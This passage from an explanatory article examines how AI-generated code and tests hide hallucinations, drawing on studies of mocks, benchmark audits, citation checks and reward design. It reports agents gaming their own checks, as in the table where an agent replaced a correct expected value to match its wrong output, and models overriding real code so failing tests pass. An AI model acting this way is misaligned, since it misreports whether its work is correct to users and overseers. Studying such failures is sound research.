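`Store` has an `upload` method but no `upload_text` method. The test still passes because the mock creates `upload_text` when the program looks it up, and line coverage of `save_report` is 100%. With a real `Store`, the same call raises an `AttributeError`, so the mock prevents the error that makes invented methods easy to find.

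The test's author can prevent this by basing the mock on the real class:

```python
from unittest.mock import create_autospec

store = create_autospec(Store, instance=True)
```

This mock has only the methods of `Store` and checks their arguments, so the test now fails at `upload_text`. The shorter form `Mock(spec=Store)` also rejects the invented method, but it accepts wrong arguments to the real methods.

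A mock with a specification still can't show what the real method does. Suppose a program looks up a customer and expects `None` if the customer doesn't exist, but the real method raises an exception. If the test's author makes the same mistake and sets the mock to return `None`, the test passes, because all the names are real and the test assumes the same made-up behavior as the program.

An invented name in a test can stop it from checking anything. For example, a test might call `store.upload.called_once()` on a mock to check that the program uploaded something. The real method is `assert_called_once`, but in older versions of Python the mock created `called_once` when the test used it, so the test passed whether or not the program had uploaded anything.

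Models that write tests sometimes replace real code without using a mock. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that when a test did not compile or run, models often added new classes to override existing code instead of correcting the test. If such a test then passes, it has checked the model's replacement rather than the program's own code.

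### One false belief in both the code and its tests

A model that misinterprets a task can write the same mistake into both the program and the test's expected output, so the test passes. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code detected only 14% of the faults, far fewer than tests they wrote independently did.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, warn that the same agreement can occur in bug repair, where a model's extra test may pass on its own patch but fail on the developer's fix. They define hallucination to include patches that pass every available test but depart from the intended behaviour, so a passing suite cannot rule out hallucination. They had models write an extra test for each bug. A useful test fails on the original program and passes on the developer's corrected version.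 Of 185 misunderstandings the researchers identified in these tests, 46 came from leaving out a condition needed to trigger the bug.

Running a new test on the old program catches tests of that kind, because they pass before the fix. It doesn't catch a false belief behind both the patch and the test. If the patch produces the wrong result and the test checks for that same result, the test fails before the patch and passes after it, as a good test would.

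*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents check their own work. Six models, working as agents that could run and revise their code, made 1,020 attempts at 17 tasks from finite element analysis, which predicts how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. Of the 926 attempts that ended with a submission, 249 (about 27%) failed the researchers' independent tests.

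The researchers then looked for weaknesses in the agents' own checks. A submission could have several.

| Weakness | Share of the 249 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests omit relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| General checks treated as proof | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as symmetry, which wrong results can also have |
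| Code and test share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a property of the material in the same way in both |
| Agent changes the test to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changes the code after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula, and a quantity that cannot be negative became negative |
| Assertion too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected result, so an answer of zero would pass |

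So narrow tests were a far more common weakness than shared errors, at least in this field. The percentages are approximate because language models assigned the categories. Three models gave identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth settled the rest. The researchers examined only failures, so the figures don't show how often correct programs had equally weak tests.

Writing good tests turned out to be a different skill from writing good code. Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write programs in one experiment and tests in another, without running either. A test counted as a success only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both.

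The researchers then gave the two jobs to two agents. The tester worked from the task description and could run the other agent's program but not read its source code. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program whose result matched a known solution to within about a hundred-billionth. GPT-6 Astra, as the tester, tried other shapes and loads, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After one correction, four still failed. Astra then added a test that moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should move the interior equally. The test failed, which led Fable to find a wrong derivative. The final version passed all 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

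With Astra writing the code and Fable testing it, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 78.8% for the best single agent. Part of the difference may come from the models rather than from separating writing and testing, since the researchers did not test Astra or Fable as single agents that could run their code. In 16 of the 170 attempts with two agents, the tester still approved a program that failed the independent evaluation.

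A tester, human or model, still needs to know what the program should do. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) finds that giving models a written description of the intended behaviour improves the expected outputs in their tests, but people still need to check them. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) finds that writing a correct specification still takes a human. It also counts how often tests wrongly fail a correct program, which studies of bug detection can easily leave out.

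### Tests that reject correct code

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the benchmark's tests reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks.

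- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests require details of one particular solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the task description doesn't mention.
- The other 5.1% have various other flaws.

One task concerns the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The task description never mentions the name, so a correct patch that does the same work in another function fails with an `ImportError`. That error normally exposes a name the model invented, but here it occurs because the model did not guess the name the tests import.

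In another task, the original developers fixed three problems in a SymPy function at once. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem but still failed the tests.

Some models passed tests like these anyway, which is not necessarily a sign of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considers almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so the model had apparently memorized the published solution during training.

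The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which a strong model had struggled with. That is 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 if none of the others are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the group's earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter selected 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigating agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some of these tasks have tests that are too weak rather than too strict. The engineers chose incomplete testing as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review in 4.1%.

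OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests, since its own models fail them, but the examples are public, and anyone can check that the pylint description never mentions `get_annotation`. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is also compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues. They started from patches that passed and so found tests that were too weak, while OpenAI started from tasks that a model had failed, where overly strict tests show up. The two kinds of error don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different tasks and models.

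### Comparing several programs for the same task

Often there is no human fix and there are no tests. A developer can then ask a model for several programs for the same task, run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If two programs give different outputs for an input that has only one correct output, at least one of them is wrong.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a guarantee. Let *E* be the probability that a program by the model gives a wrong output on a random input. Let *I*, the *incoherence*, be the probability that two such programs give different outputs on the same input. Two programs can differ only if the first or the second is wrong, and the probability of that is at most *E* + *E*. So

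*I* ≤ 2*E*,

which means that the error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's programs are wrong at least 10% of the time.

The guarantee works in only one direction. The table shows how often two randomly chosen programs would disagree on an input if all the wrong programs gave the same wrong output on it.

| Programs that are wrong | Pairs that disagree | Error rate that the disagreement proves |
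|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | At least 9% |
| 50% | 50% | At least 25% |
| 90% | 18% | At least 9% |
| 100% | 0% | None |

Disagreement among the programs shows that something is wrong but not which program to keep, because it is the same whether 10% or 90% of them are wrong. Choosing the most common answer fails whenever most programs share the mistake. If they all share it, comparing their outputs doesn't reveal it. For example, `numpy.std` divides by *n* by default, so if every program uses that default where the task requires *n* − 1, they will all return the same wrong number.

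Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, and compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. They counted a problem as having an error if any output differed from a reference solution's. The programs disagreed with one another on 66% of the problems with errors in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP. Where the programs all agreed, they were still wrong on an average of 5% of inputs for HumanEval and 19% for MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all problems. Agreement is thus a good sign, but on MBPP the error rate when programs agreed was still more than half the overall rate.

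Using more programs, and more varied ones, reveals more errors. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs revealed 40% of the problems with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%, though fifty took about five times as much computation as ten. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share of these problems revealed from 54% to 81%, because the programs then differed more. Generating more inputs made much less difference.

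Ma and colleagues found that language models' errors cluster tightly, while human programmers' errors vary much more. A second sample from the same model is therefore weaker evidence than a second programmer's work.

The promise of no false alarms also depends on the request. Contest-style problems usually have one right answer for each input, but an ordinary request may not specify whether a search that finds nothing should return an empty list or `None`. Two programs can then disagree without either being wrong, though the disagreement shows the developer what the request left unspecified.

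## What partly checkable code implies for hallucination research

Comparing several programs can reveal that something is wrong, but not which program to reject. Deciding that requires a record of what is correct, which a public registry provides for package names. A script can check thousands of names against the registry in minutes, so researchers could use code to study hallucination in general, but only if findings about invented package names also hold for other fabrications.

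### Package names as a test bed

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on code and eight other tasks, with 10,923 prompts in all. For most tasks, software splits each answer into small units and checks each unit against a fixed source. The code task has 1,085 prompts based on questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow. Each unit is an imported package, and the source is PyPI, Python's public package registry. In the reference task, each unit is the title of a cited paper, and the source is Semantic Scholar, an index of research literature.

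A program can check a package import by looking up the package, but checking a summary requires judging whether the original article supports each statement. GPT-3.5 made these judgements and agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), which traces hallucinations to associations between pieces of text, uses only the benchmark tasks that programs can check, including package imports. Its labels therefore don't depend on another model's judgement.

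If code is a good stand-in for other domains, models that invent more packages should also hallucinate more in those domains. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Invented packages | Invented references | Unsupported facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4% | 33% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 62% | 17% |
| Llama-3 70B | 6% | 56% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 78% | 52% |
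| RedPajama 3B | 4% | 70% | 68% |

GPT-4 and RedPajama 3B invented packages equally often, but RedPajama invented references far more often. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation, calculated from the rounded rates, is close to 0 between invented packages and invented references, and about −0.3 between packages and biographies. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tasks rank the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated. With so few models, even −0.3 is not clearly different from 0. Ravichander and colleagues ranked the models by a score that also accounts for refusals, and they also concluded that no single task predicts the others well.

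This is weak evidence that the tendencies are unrelated. Of the 14 models, 12 had package rates between 4% and 7%, so chance and rounding largely determine their order. The prompts also differ. The code task uses ordinary programming questions, while the reference task asks for papers supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus. The right response to such requests is to decline, and GPT-4 did so about half the time. Its 33% rate covers only the prompts it answered, so part of the gap between 4% and 33% comes from the choice of prompts. The models are also from 2024 or earlier.

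The causes of hallucination seem to differ between tasks too. Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections of the kind used in training and found 13 of GPT-4's 25 distinct invented package names and 21 of Llama-3 70B's 29. Some were modules from other people's private projects, and others were functions the model had mistaken for packages. When models described meetings between historical figures who had never been alive at the same time, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. When models got a US senator's education wrong, the correct answer was often in the collection. Removing misleading package names from training data might therefore reduce invented imports without improving the answers about senators. For most models, the collections were only a substitute for the real training data, which the developers have not published.

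An exact label can still be wrong. The list of invented packages includes `win32com` and `rest_framework`, two real modules that programmers install from PyPI as `pywin32` and `djangorestframework`. It also includes `your_module`, which looks like a placeholder for the user to replace. A PyPI lookup can also miss an error. It would accept `import Pillow`, which fails in Python, because the registry has a package of that name. Private code has no public registry, and Gao and colleagues note that this makes hallucinations there harder to detect.

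Code is therefore a good place to study when models invent names and how to stop them. A model's hallucination rate in code has not yet proved a reliable measure of how much it hallucinates elsewhere.

### How the checker shapes the count

When a study defines hallucinations as the errors a tool reports, its results depend on the tool as well as the model. Miranda-Pena and colleagues counted four types of Python error, and Ravichander and colleagues counted names missing from PyPI. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models but leaves out wrong outputs. None of these counts would include the function that shortens `prices.csv` to `price`.

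*Delulu* calls its results a lower bound on hallucination. It leaves out logic faults and outdated functions because labelling them would require a project's own tests, another model's judgement or human raters, all of which would add errors to the labels.

The lower bound applies to samples that the researchers chose for their difficulty, so the rate in ordinary code could be lower. Some failures may also be unrelated to hallucination. The StarCoder2 models often kept writing past the end of the gap they had to fill, which probably contributed to their low pass rates of 19% and 37%.

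The same answers can give very different results under different measures. *Delulu* also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of answers that resemble the prepared fabrication more closely than the original code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B this rate was 1.0%, although its code failed on 15.5% of the distinct gaps it filled. StarCoder2-15B had the lowest rate, 0.7%, but failed on 63% of the gaps. An answer with a different invented name can go uncounted if the rest of it resembles the original.

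Suppose a share *h* of a model's programs contain a fabrication and the checker can detect a share *v* of those. The reported rate is then *h* × *v*, and the checker misses fabrications in a share *h* × (1 − *v*) of all programs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Programs with a fabrication | Share the checker detects | Reported rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 60% | 12% | 8% |
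| New model with fewer fabrications | 10% | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| New model with less visible ones | 20% | 30% | 6% | 14% |

The two new models have the same reported rate, but one leaves more than three times as many fabrications undetected. A falling rate shows that a model makes fewer of the mistakes the checker detects, which benefits developers, but it doesn't show that the model has fewer false beliefs about libraries.

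The rate can also fall when the model hasn't changed. Somebody may register an invented package name, or a library may start accepting any keyword argument. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to keep the checker and the library versions fixed and have people examine a random sample of the programs that passed.

There is some evidence that the share of faults a checker detects depends on how capable the model is. In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), models wrote programs for quantum physics problems. Weaker models failed mainly because of code errors and misused library functions, while stronger ones tended to produce inaccurate numbers. A study that counted only crashes would miss more of the stronger models' faults and so exaggerate their advantage.

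### Citations that exist but do not support the claim

Researchers study invented citations for the same reason they study invented packages. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a cited work either exists or doesn't. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

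1. They searched for each title in two large indexes, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works and corrected badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.
4. They compared the unmatched share with its level before chatbots became common, and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

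The last step is necessary because some real references also fail to match, for instance when no index covers the source. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. They consider this a likely lower bound because they check only titles and tolerate small differences, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would pass.

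*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in The Lancet that verified 97.1 million references with a DOI or PubMed ID, two standard identifiers for papers. The study found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026, but Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The figures are not directly comparable, because the Lancet study identified individual fabrications while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess. The Lancet study also did not check references without an identifier, which probably explains part of the difference.

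Neither study tested whether the real references supported the papers' claims. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked both whether references existed and whether they supported the claims. It examined 4,863 citations from three openly available models that had searched biomedical databases to answer unsolved research questions. Only 0.7% of the identifiers didn't resolve. A language model read the title and abstract of each real paper and judged that 15.9% didn't support the claim. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for a vaccine's efficacy but cited the identifier of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

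The 15.9% is less certain than the 0.7%. A second model's estimate was 10.6%, and non-experts who checked a sample agreed with the models only weakly to moderately. Many other citations only partly supported their claims (46.7% in the paper's table, but 28.1% in its text). But even 10.6% is about 15 times the share of invented identifiers.

The parallel with code extends to the mistakes that the checks themselves make.

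| | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Look up the name in a library or registry | Look up the title or identifier in an index |
| Real, but wrong here | `rstrip` removes too many letters | An eye study supports a vaccine claim |
| False alarm | A real package is not installed | A database temporarily refuses a request |
| Invention that later passes | Somebody registers the package name | Several papers copy the reference |
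| Content check | Compare the output with a known answer | Read the paper and judge whether it supports the claim |

Jeong's first count produced false alarms because it treated temporary refusals by the databases as missing papers, which overstated fabrication more than tenfold. Zhao and colleagues accept a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented title could pass once enough papers cite it.

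Code's advantage over citations is largely that its existence check runs automatically. Python looks for a module whenever a program imports it, but a journal can print a reference that nobody has looked up. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verified AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

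Content is easier to check in code when somebody knows the right output for a given input, because they can compare it with what the code returns. That kind of comparison can't settle whether a paper supports a claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 30% of GPT-4o's statements had no support in the sources, even though the model could search the web.

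Citations also offer a partial test of Krycho's inference that a visible fabrication is a reason to suspect everything around it. In papers with unmatched references, the real references skewed towards prominent authors more than those in comparable papers did, and invented references show the same skew. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models had also suggested many of the real references. Citing prominent authors isn't an error, however, so the result suggests only that models helped produce the rest of the list.

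### What remains after the visible errors are gone

If a check removes only fabrications that raise errors, the ones that don't make up a larger share of those left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 fabrications raise errors and that running the code removes 95% of those 60. Of the 43 fabrications left, 40 raise no error.

| | Raise an error | Silent | Total | Silent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
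| Before the check | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| After the check | 3 | 40 | 43 | 93% |

The check removes none of the silent faults, so a reviewer finds a smaller share of the faults that remain. If careful reading finds 80% of the visible faults and 20% of the silent ones, a reviewer would have found 56 of the original 100 faults without the check, but finds only about 10 of the 43 left after it. The reviewer could easily conclude that the code is cleaner than it is.

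Total harm still falls, though by a smaller percentage than the number of faults. If a visible fault wastes one hour and a silent one ten, the time lost drops from 460 hours to 403, a reduction of 12%, although 57% of the faults are gone.

The benefit can disappear if some repairs hide the error. If 6 of the 57 repairs replaced an invented name with a real function that does the wrong thing, 46 silent faults would remain, more than at the start, and the time lost would rise to 463 hours. Harm could also increase if people read code less carefully once it runs.

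Faults that survive the usual checks are common in at least one field, security. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 valid runs in which AI agents repaired code, and confirms silent security failures in 170 of them (16.5%). Neither the tests nor review by a language model was enough to expose these failures. The runs came from two sets of security-focused tasks, so the share may be different in ordinary programming.

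### Training on the results of running code

Developers can run a model's code to train the model as well as to check its output. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several programs for a task, software runs them and gives each a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those with higher rewards. If the reward depended only on whether a program ran, a program with a silent fault would get the same reward as a correct one.

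Adding tests to the reward means that training can reduce silent faults, if the tests cover them. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) describes training on C++ tasks in which the software scores individual requirements. In one example, a program compiles but accepts telephone numbers that the task tells it to reject. A user might not notice this for months, but a test for that requirement lowers the program's reward immediately.

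*RLPF* (2026) uses a reward that favours programs that are both correct and fast. After training, compilation failures fell from 266 to 131, and correct programs rose from 34 to 167. Correct programs therefore rose by 133 while compilation failures fell by 135, so on a test set of fixed size, all other outcomes combined, including wrong outputs, would have grown by only two. This counts against the fear that training mostly turns crashes into silent failures, though individual programs may have moved in both directions. Runtime failures rose slightly, which the paper attributes to more programs reaching execution.

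The result is less reassuring about false beliefs. According to *RLPF*, most of the improvement came from code that fitted the expected format and compiled. A program also counted as correct if it passed the paper's own correctness check, so one with faults outside that check would still have earned a full reward.

Experiments that give models feedback without training them show a larger gap between visible and silent faults. In *PROBE* (2026), feedback reduced compilation errors most, while crashes, timeouts and wrong outputs changed less. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) finds the same difference in small models, which often fixed undefined names but seldom fixed code that failed assertions. Hamdi and colleagues found that agents able to run their code solved some tasks that single attempts never solved, but did worse on others.

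These experiments may be a poor guide to training. A model repairing code receives the error message, while reinforcement learning often reduces the result to a number, so a crash and a wrong output can receive the same reward. A better experiment would train one copy of a model with a reward for code that runs and another with a reward for code that passes tests, then evaluate both with tests not used in training. The evidence suggests that execution feedback reduces visible faults and can reduce silent faults that the tests detect. Its effect on other silent faults remains unclear.

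### What pass-or-fail scoring rewards

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucination begins as a statistical error and persists because of how developers score models. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The parameter names of a rarely used function may be like birthdays in this respect, although naming conventions make them easier to guess.

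Later training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but most benchmarks discourage this. If a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, score answers this way.

They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

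*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. With 0.75 it costs 3, although the paper gives 2. Kalai and colleagues want to add such targets to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because separate hallucination tests have less influence on developers.

Applied to code, the two scoring rules give these results:

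| What the model produces | Pass or fail | Target of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program that passes | 1 | 1 |
| Program with a silent fault that the tests miss | 1 | 1 |
| Admission that it does not know | 0 | 0 |
| Program that stops at an invented name | 0 | −3 |
| Program with a silent fault that the tests catch | 0 | −3 |

Under pass-or-fail scoring, inventing a name scores no worse than admitting uncertainty, so guessing can't lower a model's score. This scoring also rewards agents for checking, because an agent that is unsure whether an option is called `digits` or `precision` can read the documentation or try both. But `numpy.std` returns a plausible number even if the agent doesn't know whether it divides by n or n − 1, so running the code alone gives the agent no reason to look it up.

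A confidence target penalizes wrong guesses, but a program with a silent fault that the tests miss still earns full marks. The target therefore applies to the chance of passing the tests rather than the chance of being correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program has an 80% chance of passing and a 60% chance of being correct. With a target of 0.75, submitting it earns 0.2 points on average, so the model should submit it. If the tests caught every fault, submitting it would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model should abstain.
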